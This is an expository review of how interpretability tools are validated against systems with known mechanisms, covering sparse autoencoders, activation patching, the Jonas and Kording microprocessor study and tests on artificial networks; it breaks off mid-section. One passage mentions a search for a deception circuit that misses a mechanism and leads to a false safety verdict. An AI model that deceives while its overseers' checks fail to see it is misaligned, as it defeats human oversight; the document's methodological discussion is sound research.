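# Biological circuits with known function as tests for interpretability tools

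## Why interpretability tools need systems whose workings are already known

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units, called neurons after brain cells, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, billions of them in a large language model, and nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network gets from a question to an answer. Interpretability is the attempt to work out those steps afterwards. An interpretability tool takes a network's weights or its activity (the values of its units while it handles an input) and produces a claim about what some part of the network represents or does, for example that one unit responds to dogs or that a certain dozen connections compare two dates.

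Nobody knows the correct explanation of how a large AI model works, so when an interpretability tool gives a wrong one, the error is hard to catch. One remedy is to test the tool on a system that people already understand, and some animal circuits look like good candidates. Biologists have spent decades using electrodes, drugs and microscopes to study the cells that detect motion in a rabbit's eye or a fly's brain, and their conclusions don't depend on the tools being tested. Ground truth is knowledge of how a system works that comes from outside the tool being tested. A reference answer is a written statement of that knowledge, used to score the tool's output.

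### The parts of an animal circuit

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own, usually as brief electrical pulses called spikes. One neuron acts on another at a contact point called a synapse. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical that changes the receiving cell's voltage. Excitation raises that voltage and makes the receiving cell more active, while inhibition keeps it low. The effect depends on both the chemical and the receiving cell's receptors, so the same chemical can excite one neuron and inhibit its neighbour.

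Experimenters often summarise a neuron by its tuning curve, a plot of its response against one property of the stimulus. For example, they might show a cell bars moving in twelve directions and count the spikes for each. The peak of the curve marks the direction to which the cell responds most, but the curve does not show how that preference arises. Anatomists make a connectome, a map of which neurons connect and by how many synapses, by tracing neurons through stacks of electron-microscope images. A connectome resembles the weights of an artificial network with much of the information missing. A synapse count is only a rough guide to the strength of a connection, and the map alone often does not show whether the connection excites or inhibits.

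### Three families of tool

Feature discovery is the search for features, which are properties of the input or task that a network represents, often as directions in its activity. If a layer has a thousand neurons, its activity at any moment is a list of a thousand numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern across that list, such as one neuron up by two, another down by one, and so on. Researchers look for patterns rather than single neurons because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

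The most common tool for finding such patterns is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds the first network's activity from a few active units at a time. It has two halves. An encoder turns the activity h into a much longer list z, in which most entries should be zero, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original. Training adjusts both halves to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard form, which in simplified notation is

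L = average over inputs of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

The first term, ‖h − ĥ‖², is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between each neuron's true and rebuilt activity. The second, ‖z‖₁, is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all the entries of z. The number λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The penalty uses absolute values instead of a count of the active entries because a count stays flat under small adjustments and then jumps, which leaves gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment by which networks learn) with no slope to follow. However, penalizing absolute values also shrinks entries that ought to be large. The autoencoder could also lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every entry of z and enlarging the decoder to compensate, so designers fix the length of each decoder column at one. A popular variant, TopK,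 drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries.

After training, each decoder column is a candidate feature. A person, or now often another language model, looks at the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and writes a label for it.

**Ablation and activation patching.** Ablation removes or silences a component to see what changes; neuroscientists call it a lesion. Activation patching is gentler and overwrites the component's activity with activity recorded on a different input. For a set of components S, an input x, a network f and some score M of its output, the effect is

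effect of S = M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with S overwritten)

In an example from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a language model processes "the capital of France is", but one component's activity is replaced with its activity from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about the country. The test cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

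Repeating the method over many components yields a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test whether the circuit is necessary by removing it to see if the behaviour suffers, and whether it is sufficient by overwriting everything else to see if the behaviour survives. Redundancy can easily make the test for necessity misleading. If either of two pathways could do the job alone, ablating one changes nothing, which can be mistaken for evidence that the ablated pathway does nothing.

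**Gradient attribution.** Patching needs a fresh run of the network for every component, which becomes expensive when there are millions. Attribution estimates the same effects from the gradient, the rate at which the output score would change if a component's activity h changed slightly:

effect ≈ (∂M/∂h) × (h on the original input − h on the altered input)

Barez and colleagues describe a version for connections that estimates the effect of every connection at once, using two forward runs and one backward pass. It needs so few passes because it treats the network as linear between the two inputs. Suppose a unit passes on only the part of its signal above 1, and the signal is 0.5 on the original input and 3 on the altered one. The swap raises the unit's output from 0 to 2, but the estimate is zero because the gradient at 0.5 is zero.

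### The validation problem

These tools nearly always return a result, and it often looks sensible. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. Some regions of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested thousands of locations without correcting for the few that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from artificial networks. Attribution maps can still look plausible after someone scrambles the network's weights, and sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in untrained language models. Running the same tool on a scrambled network is therefore a useful control, though the paper notes that it is a low bar. It can expose a tool that finds mechanisms where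 there are none, but it cannot show which of two explanations of a trained network is right.

Researchers mostly rely on proxy scores to judge interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders are usually scored on reconstruction, since if a few active units reproduce a model's activity well, they are presumably the right units. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this assumption on artificial data built from features they had chosen. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each sample from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with exactly the right number of units and sparsity. When every feature was equally common, three of the four reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the data but found almost none of the true features; one of them matched 3 out of 3,200.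 The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

The same group then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features, and compared normal autoencoders with versions in which some components stayed at or near random values throughout training. The partly random versions scored about as well as the normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting concepts from a few units, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted editing of the model. These scores therefore cannot show whether the normal autoencoders found real features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also argues, on theoretical grounds,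 that autoencoders do not in general recover the true features, and that features which overlap with many others come out shrunken or vanish.

For circuits the usual proxy is faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's output when researchers overwrite everything outside it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a crude circuit can match the full network on one input while differing from it nearly everywhere else. Averaging over many inputs helps, but overwriting the rest of the network also changes the signals that reach the circuit, so a circuit may score well because it handles unusual signals well. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that four discovery methods had produced in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending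 on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score was worse at matching the full model's answers on new prompts. This second test also measures behaviour with the rest of the network overwritten, so it shows only that the better circuit in a pair behaves well. Stronger evidence comes from a test network with a mechanism that researchers had built in, where some circuits with worse behaviour received higher faithfulness scores than that mechanism.

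Even an explanation that reproduces a network's behaviour perfectly may not be the right one, because many incompatible explanations can do the same. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, on the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit in it, and they found 85 that reproduced the behaviour without error. Each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, which gave about 45,500 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another. Wider networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several functions at once had fewer, so a toy network with a single task may overstate the problem. The researchers accept that large models may differ,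 but reasonably ask anyone who believes they do to show why.

An explanation that predicts what a network will do and lets an engineer change it may be enough for some purposes, such as correcting a known fault, even if other explanations also fit. The case for accepting such an explanation is much weaker when the claim is that a mechanism is absent. Barez and colleagues consider a researcher who searches a simplified stand-in for a model, finds no circuit for deception, and declares the model safe. The stand-in may match the model's outputs through a different mechanism, in which case the search would reveal little about the original.

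Recent reviews describe the same gap from several sides:

- Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They note that the field has not agreed on standard test subjects, and ask what its fruit fly should be.
- *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports no accepted measure of whether an interpretation is faithful, complete or useful.
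- *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) comes to it from outside the field and finds no consensus on how to judge an interpretation complete, minimal or general.
- *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of method on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. None passes all three, and sparse autoencoders fail outright on reproducibility.

Barez and colleagues go further and leave open whether explanations of a network's mechanism have an objective ground truth at all. Part of that doubt is about the level of description, because two people can explain the same circuit at different levels and both be right. It helps to separate these levels before asking whether anyone knows the correct explanation at each level.

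### Four things one can know about a circuit

Consider an old-fashioned two-note doorbell.

| Kind of knowledge | Question | The doorbell |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What does it compute? | Someone at the door presses a button, and two notes sound in the hall |
| Wiring | Which parts connect to which? | Button, transformer and chime box form one loop of wire |
| Algorithm | By what steps? | On the press, strike the first bar; on the release, strike the second |
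| Physical mechanism | What makes each step happen? | Current in a coil pulls an iron plunger onto one bar; a spring throws it back onto the other |

A visitor who presses a two-note doorbell knows only its function. An electrician who has traced the cable knows the wiring, but the same diagram would fit both a bell with a plunger that strikes the notes and a box with a chip that plays a recording of them. Holding the button down distinguishes the two, because the plunger strikes one note and does not strike the second until the button is released, whereas the recording plays to the end. This test reveals something about the algorithm without opening the box, but not whether a coil or a small motor moves the striker. Knowing the physics is not enough either. An engineer who finds the coil, plunger and spring loose on a bench can explain exactly how they move and may still mistake them for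 part of an electric door lock. Cutting the cable, the equivalent of an ablation, silences every one of these designs and so cannot distinguish them.

The scheme adapts one by the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the computation, the algorithm and the implementation. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends Marr's scheme to interpretability researchers and illustrates it with a cash register. The computation is addition, the algorithm could use decimal or binary numbers, and the implementation could use gears or silicon. For animal circuits, it is useful to split implementation into wiring and physical mechanism, because biologists study the two with different methods. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar separation in its plans for detailed brain simulations, which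 call for maps of connections and, as a distinct task, measurements of neural activity.

These distinctions determine which claims a reference answer can test. If a sparse autoencoder returns a direction labelled "leftward motion", the label is a claim about the function of a part, and a tuning curve can contradict it. A list of important connections is a claim about wiring, specifically about which connections matter for one behaviour. A connectome can refute it by showing that a listed connection does not exist, but cannot confirm that an existing connection matters. Claims about the algorithm need evidence about the order and nature of the steps, which is usually the hardest to get.

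The algorithm is also what AI researchers most lack. They can read every weight of an artificial network, and they know that the physical mechanism is arithmetic on a chip. Engineers know all four things about a microprocessor, which is rare, and neuroscientists have tried their own methods on one. Researchers also know the algorithm of a planted circuit, a mechanism they have deliberately built into an artificial network. In animals, the algorithm can remain unknown even when the wiring is fully mapped. He et al. note that a map of all the neurons and connections in the tiny worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour. Testing a tool on a circuit like that is much like testing it on a language model, because the wiring is known and the algorithm is not.

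## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined molecular biologists trying to repair a radio with the methods they used on cells. They would collect many identical radios, fire metal particles at them from close range, and record which damaged part went with which fault. Lazebnik judged understanding by whether someone could fix a broken radio, and he argued that biologists' usual approach was badly suited to doing so.

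Fifteen years later, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a version of this thought experiment. They thought a radio was too simple to stand in for a brain, so they chose a processor used in early home computers and studied it as if it were an animal. Engineers already understand the chip completely, so a poor result would count against the neuroscience methods. This matters for interpretability because AI researchers use methods closely related to some of these, and Mineault and colleagues recommend that they borrow more from neuroscience.

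### The chip and its textbook explanation

The MOS 6502 is an eight-bit processor from 1975. It ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari Video Game System. It is built from transistors, which are switches with three terminals. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. A group called Visual6502 had already stripped the casing from several chips with hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through light microscopes. They then used software and hand labelling to recover the connections among 3,510 transistors. One layer did not show in the photographs, so the group inferred from the layout the locations of another 1,018 transistors, which only hold wires at a high voltage by default.

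The result is a connectome of the chip, accurate enough to run in simulation. The simulator records the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording used it to run three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated as three behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, enough for more than 250 frames. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was far too slow and nobody had yet reconstructed the joystick hardware.

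Computer science students learn how such a processor works, so the reference answer is easy to write down. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns each instruction into signals that switch parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one byte each), the decoder switches on the arithmetic logic unit to add them, and the chip stores the result. The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is built from one-bit adders. These are made of logic gates, each with a few transistors.

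Jonas and Kording hoped that a good method would recover some of this hierarchy. This standard is stricter than Lazebnik's, since people can sometimes fix or change a system they do not understand. Kamoun (2017) made this point in reply to Lazebnik in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, arguing that genome editors can "hack" an organism much as programmers change software. Jonas and Kording set no numerical threshold for success. They judged each result by whether it brought them closer to the textbook account, so their verdicts are partly subjective.

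### Wiring and lesions

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first examines the chip's wiring. For the part of the chip that holds three registers, it uses a statistical model to sort transistors into types according to what they connect to, through which terminals and at what distance. One group contained transistors that store a value in step with the clock. Two consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled the traffic between the registers and a shared set of wires. The groups largely matched the transistors' roles, but they were not physically different cell types, because the chip has only one physical type of transistor. This grouping may be the most useful result in the study, although it gives no indication that the chip follows instructions.

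Next they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each one permanently on, and checked whether the system got as far as drawing the first frame of each game. Lesions to 1,565 transistors had no effect, and lesions to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them is probably off by one.)

The chip has no transistor specific to *Donkey Kong*, though a neuroscientist with the same data from an animal might announce the discovery of a *Donkey Kong* neuron. The chip's transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two bits, and a game will start without a transistor whose job it doesn't need before its first frame. In their 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might call the transistors that only one game needed "uniquely responsible" for that game. They changed this to the more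 careful "uniquely necessary" in the published version. The experiment measured only whether each transistor was necessary for the first frame of three games.

A two-bit adder is small enough to follow by hand and shows how the mistake arises. It adds two numbers between 0 and 3 (00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary), starting with the right-hand digits. An XOR gate produces the right-hand digit of the answer, and an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, produces the carry into the next column. The adder then combines the left-hand digits with the carry to get the rest of the answer.

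Suppose program X computes 1 + 2, or 01 + 10 in binary. The right-hand digits add up to 1 with no carry, and the left-hand digits also add up to 1, so the answer is 11, or 3. Program Y computes 1 + 1, or 01 + 01. In the right-hand column, 1 + 1 gives 0 and the AND gate produces a carry, so the answer is 10, or 2. Without the AND gate, this carry is always 0. Program X still gives 3, because its addition produces no carry, but program Y gives 0. A researcher who tested only these two programs in a lesion study would call the AND gate a "program Y gate".

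| Sum | Intact adder | First carry stuck at 0 | First carry stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 (program X) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 + 1 (program Y) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Even the label depends on the type of damage. If the carry is stuck at 1 instead of 0, program Y works and program X fails, so the same part becomes a "program X gate". A better experiment would avoid both labels by measuring how the damage changes the adder's answers. A missing carry spoils exactly four of the 16 possible sums, those in which both right-hand digits are 1, and makes each of those answers too low by 2. That pattern nearly describes what the gate does, but an experimenter can see it only by choosing the inputs and recording the size of each error. In the chip study, the games fixed the inputs, and the only outcome was whether a frame appeared.

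A similar problem arises when an AI researcher ablates part of a language model and finds that only its answers to questions about dates get worse. The part may deal with dates, or it may do something more general that the other test questions didn't need.

### Tuning curves, correlations and rhythms

Many of the remaining methods need spikes, so Jonas and Kording counted every switch from off to on as a spike. They then plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A few transistors showed strong tuning, some with a single peak and others with more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording knew the circuit around the five they displayed, and none of the five is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that brightness and transistor activity both change with the stage of the game. If so, the tuning curve would predict a transistor's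 activity only while brightness and activity kept changing together.

Jonas and Kording also recorded which of 64 transistors, all of roughly average activity, switched on in the same short interval. Most pairs showed almost no correlation, but the group as a whole was strongly coordinated. They tested this by shuffling the records, which destroys any coordination between transistors but leaves each one's overall activity intact. The number of transistors that switched on together was very different in the real data. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weakly correlated pairs and strongly coordinated groups in neurons, and often hope that it reveals how the neurons interact. But transistors interact in a very simple way and produce nearly the same statistics, so the pattern can't be very informative about the interactions behind it.

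Brain scanners and many electrodes record the average activity of a region. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching of nearby transistors and smoothing the result over time. The averages looked a lot like brain recordings, with different rhythms in different regions. Their power spectra, which show how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency, roughly followed a power law, falling as a fixed power of the frequency. Neuroscientists often interpret such a spectrum as evidence of self-organized criticality, in which a system keeps itself balanced between order and disorder. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks in the chip's spectra. They saw no good reason to think that the processor is in a critical state, and regarded its rhythms as by-products of the computation.

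### Granger causality

Granger causality is a statistical test of whether one signal helps to predict another. To test whether region X influences region Y, an analyst fits two models of Y. The first predicts its value at time t from its own past alone, and the second also uses the past of X:

Y(t) = Σ aₖ Y(t − k) + e(t)

Y(t) = Σ aₖ′ Y(t − k) + Σ bₖ X(t − k) + e′(t)

Here e and e′ are the prediction errors, and the sums run over a chosen number of past steps. The strength of the influence is

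F = ln [ variance of e / variance of e′ ]

which is zero if the past of X adds nothing. Jonas and Kording used a conditional version, which also gives both models the past of the other regions. It is meant to remove false links that arise when a third region drives the other two. It cannot correct for a driver that nobody recorded.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied Granger causality to the average activity of five regions of the chip, using 20 past time steps. The regions were two parts of the decoder, part of the registers, the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero), and the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic). The analysis correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator and that the decoder influences the status bits. It also found that the decoder influences the registers, which fits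 the textbook account. But it linked the two parts of the decoder during *Donkey Kong*, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during *Pitfall*.

The result is mixed, and a neuroscientist without the circuit diagram could not tell which links were correct. Even if all the arrows had been correct, they would have left out most of the explanation, because an arrow from the registers to the accumulator is equally consistent with copying, adding and comparing.

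### Components that matched known signals

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors together. Non-negative matrix factorization looks for a small number of patterns that add up to the recorded activity. If X is a table of every transistor's activity over time, the method finds two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers and minimise

‖WH − X‖²

One table holds the patterns, each a list of how strongly every transistor takes part, and the other shows how active each pattern is at each moment. Jonas and Kording said they used six patterns, or components, because that number gave the most interpretable results. They then compared each component's activity with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they knew.

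Several components clearly matched a signal in the chip. One followed the clock and another followed the clock's opposite phase, which fits the 6502's two-phase clock. A third followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These matches are better than the tuning curves because the signals have the roles that the matches suggest. A researcher who had never seen a processor would learn something from them. Still, every program uses the clock and the read-write signal, and neither shows what the chip does with the data it reads. Comparing six components with 25 signals gives 150 chances of a match, and Jonas and Kording chose particularly interpretable ones to display.

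The method is related to today's sparse autoencoders, which also rebuild activity as a sum of fixed patterns. A sparse autoencoder applied to this chip would typically have thousands of patterns instead of six, with most inactive at any moment.

A sparse autoencoder has so many patterns that it might well separate signals that six components have to blend, such as those for particular instructions. However, training it to minimize squared error still favors capturing whatever causes the most variation, and on a processor much of that comes from the clock. Korznikov and colleagues saw something similar in their artificial data, where most of the autoencoders recovered mainly the features that occurred most often. Even a complete list of signals would give only what the doorbell table calls the functions of parts, and researchers would still have to work out the steps of the algorithm.

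### Objections and replies

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study. In *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (Science News, 2016), Jonas describes a workshop where some people said they had had the same idea years before, while others accused him and his coauthor of attacking a straw man.

The most obvious objection is that a chip is not a brain. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, and they have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. A processor can run any number of programs, whereas in the brain, as Sejnowski put it, the software is the hardware, and it changes with everything the animal learns. Jonas and Kording accept most of these differences but reply that many of them should make the chip easier to analyse, because it is deterministic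 and tiny, and an experimenter can record or change any part of it.

Redundancy limits what we can infer about brains from the lesion counts. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, compares them with an experiment on zebrafish larvae, in which researchers destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity correlated with swimming. The damage usually altered the fish's behaviour instead of abolishing it, and after one lesion, in an area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often. So we shouldn't expect 44% of neurons to be indispensable, as 44% of the transistors were. But the mistake in the adder example doesn't depend on redundancy. A part of a brain or a chip can be necessary for one task and not for another without being specialized for either.

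The straw-man complaint concerns how Jonas and Kording used the methods. They call their approach a "naïve use" of standard tools, and they ran each analysis more or less once, without following up surprising results as a laboratory would. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University, quoted in Communications of the ACM, agreed with their general point but objected that one group's failure does not show that a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialized tools and theories. His objection seems right about the question in the paper's title, whether a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor. The study is much stronger evidence about the reliability of individual results. Papers often present a tuning curve or a set of Granger arrows as a finding by itself, and on the chip several such findings would have been wrong. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory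 told Science News that the view in the paper was one that most thoughtful people in the field already held.

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), object to the choice of behaviour. They consider ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing to be a fragment of activity and hardly a behaviour. They add that recording a whole game with a human player and analysing it with better algorithms would fail too, because nobody had a hypothesis about what the processor needed to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game, including how objects move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip meets those needs.

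Their best example is the barn owl, which locates sounds by the difference in arrival time between its two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could do this with delay lines and cells that respond when two signals arrive together. They doubt that, without this theory, anyone would have recognised the matching circuit that biologists later found in the owl. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different circuit, so the theory gave biologists a circuit to look for but no guarantee of finding it.

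Jonas and Kording concede that their games were a poor way to isolate a computation. Even so, the proposed remedy fits the chip less well than the owl, because a careful study of the game would mostly explain the game rather than the processor. The rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the game's program, and the same processor could run a word processor with the same cycle of fetching and decoding instructions. To discover that cycle, an experimenter would need to compare many programs or write very simple ones.

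One argument is that better experiments would have worked. Benster suggests starting with single transistors. An experimenter could set the voltages on one to learn that it is a switch, then stimulate small groups to identify the logic gates, then control the inputs of larger blocks to find the adders. Combined with the wiring diagram, these results might well produce the hierarchy that engineers recognise. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that lesions would have been far more meaningful if they could have controlled which code the processor was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor had any.

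In the 2016 talk *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, Kording considers how to make each method work. For lesions, Kording proposes using targeted instructions instead of whole games, and for tuning curves, running many programs and relating the activity to the instructions. Matrix factorization would need far more data from far more varied states, and the wiring analysis would need a way to infer hierarchical structure. After the slides on regional rhythms and Granger causality, Kording writes "No idea!" about how to make these methods work.

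The main difficulty with Benster's programme is knowing where one block ends and the next begins. Engineers drew the boundaries on the chip, but nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy, as Benster acknowledges. Coward (2024), in *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena*, argues that people understand computers because they can translate between levels of description, and that they can do this because every level uses the same two kinds of process, instructions and the reading or writing of data. Methods that treat all the components as alike can predict how hot a computer will get but not how it carries out a particular task, which depends on each transistor's own connections. The regional averages are a good example of what Coward is criticising. Coward thinks natural selection has pushed brains towards modular hierarchies too, but that theory is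 contested and would not show where the modules are.

### Later tests on the same chip

Researchers have discussed the study far more often than they have repeated it. One real extension is *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022), which added a reference answer with a numerical score, something the chip had lacked. Wang and Kording briefly changed the state of each transistor in the simulator and recorded which others changed within the next half-cycle of the clock. The wiring diagram could not supply this answer because it shows which transistors are connected but not which one affects the other. To avoid duplicates, they kept only transistors whose activity differed from that of all the others. They repeated the procedure in 320 stretches of *Donkey Kong*.

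Real effects were rare, with about 300 of 36,000 pairs having one in the first stretch. The effects also changed over time. One transistor, with an indirect link to the clock, affected a large part of the chip at one moment and almost nothing at another. So a lesion or a patch at a single moment can mislead even when the measurement is perfect.

Wang and Kording then tested whether different methods could recover these effects from recordings made without intervention. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of its predicted links that are real, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for predicting a link. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of all pairs that have a real link, which was less than 0.01 in that first stretch.

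On *Donkey Kong*, Granger causality averaged 0.13, the same as plain correlation, so using timing information didn't improve the average score. On a more forgiving measure, Granger causality scored 0.81, which means that a real link outranked a false one 81% of the time. But only 300 of the 36,000 pairs were real links, so an average real link would still rank below roughly 6,800 false ones.

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, scored 0.48 on the same test. Wang and Kording had trained it on known effects among the transistors in one half of the chip and tested it on the other half, at times not included in the training data. Although it was trained only on *Donkey Kong*, it scored 0.44 on *Pitfall* and 0.49 on *Space Invaders*. The comparison somewhat favors the transformer, because the older methods had no examples to learn from. The approach would also be hard to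 use on a brain, since neuroscientists rarely have thousands of confirmed causal links from one half to train on. Even a transformer that scored 1 would identify only which transistors affect which others, and someone would still have to discover the fetch-and-decode cycle.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) argues that attention maps, probes and activation patching repeat the original study's mistakes by mapping correlations in systems whose structure nobody has a theory of. This is too hasty about patching, which is an intervention on inputs that the researcher chooses. In the two-bit adder, copying the first carry from program Y's run into program X's run changes the answer from 3 to 5. This shows directly that a carry is worth 2, which the lesions in the chip study could not have shown.

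It is still unclear whether current interpretability tools would do better on the 6502. Jonas told Communications of the ACM that the pair hoped to move on to much larger designs such as Berkeley's RISC-V processors, but no such study seems to have appeared. Apparently no one has published a test of a sparse autoencoder on the 6502's transistors either, even though the simulator exists and the 25 known signals would be a good start on a reference answer.

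## Analysis methods tested on artificial networks with known answers

A microprocessor follows a stored program, unlike a brain or a language model. Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison, and researchers can read every weight in them and switch off any part. They still need to know something about the network for certain, to use as a reference answer. Depending on the study, this may be the network's architecture, its connections, the functions it has learned, or a mechanism that someone planted in it.

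### Similar activity from different mechanisms

Neuroscientists often judge a computer model of vision by how well it predicts an animal's brain activity. They show the same images to the model and the animal, approximate each recorded neuron's response by a weighted sum of the activity of the model's units, and correlate the predicted responses with the real ones. Some also use these scores to infer the brain's design. For example, if recurrent networks, which feed activity back to earlier stages, score higher than feedforward ones, they take this as evidence that the brain relies on feedback.

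Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this inference using a known artificial network in place of the brain. They compared this target with six candidate networks of very different designs, one of which always had the same design as the target. In all but one case, the target and its match started training from different random weights. The researchers recorded 3,000 units from each layer of the target while it processed about 3,200 images. The test was much easier than a real experiment because the recordings had no noise and the candidates always included the right answer. Han and colleagues estimate that they would have had to use at most 200 units per layer to match the coverage of real brain recordings.

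The correct design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong design scored highest for several layers in three of the six targets. For some layers of ResNet18, a feedforward network, the best match was CORnet-S, which is recurrent. A neuroscientist with these results would have wrongly concluded that the target had feedback connections.

A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), did better. It skips the fitting step and checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. If X and Y are tables of the two networks' responses, with one row per image and the average removed from each column, then

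CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. On CKA the correct design always came first, although some wrong ones came close.

Nobody has the brain's exact design among their candidates, so Han and colleagues also tested whether the methods could identify a target's general family when its exact design was left out. They compared 12 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, with 14 transformers, which use attention to combine information from any part of it. When the target was a convolutional network called ResNet34, CKA could not reliably separate the two families in seven layers, and regression could not in six. There may also be little room for improvement, since AlexNet, an older network, predicted activity in monkey brains about as well as it predicted activity in another AlexNet. Han and colleagues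 suggest choosing images on which two designs should behave differently. For example, a network with only local connections should show little interaction between distant parts of an image.

Similar activity can mislead partly because some computations account for much more of a network's activity than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input. The easy feature was a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one depended on combinations of inputs, as XOR does. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs and read both out of its last hidden layer in the same way. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in that layer's activity, and the hard one only about 5%.

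This imbalance distorts several standard analyses. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activity varies most, and here the top few clearly showed the easy feature but almost no trace of the hard one. In a similarity analysis closely related to CKA, a network that computed both features looked almost the same as one that computed only the easy feature. In another comparison, networks trained only on hard tasks appeared less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks.

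The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A hard feature can also take several forms that are not equivalent, which spreads its activity over more directions. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that "bias" may be the wrong word, since these differences reflect real differences in how the network computes. But a researcher who assumed that the largest signals were the most important would miss half of what this network does. Sparse autoencoders should be vulnerable to the same problem, since one that ignored the hard feature completely could still reproduce up to about 95% of the variation in this layer's activity.

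### Wiring inferred from activity

Other methods try to infer which neurons connect to which from recordings alone. The main difficulty is that two neurons may be active together because a third drives both. A good method should "explain away" such a correlation by accounting for the third neuron, but this works only if the method's assumptions about how neurons respond are correct.

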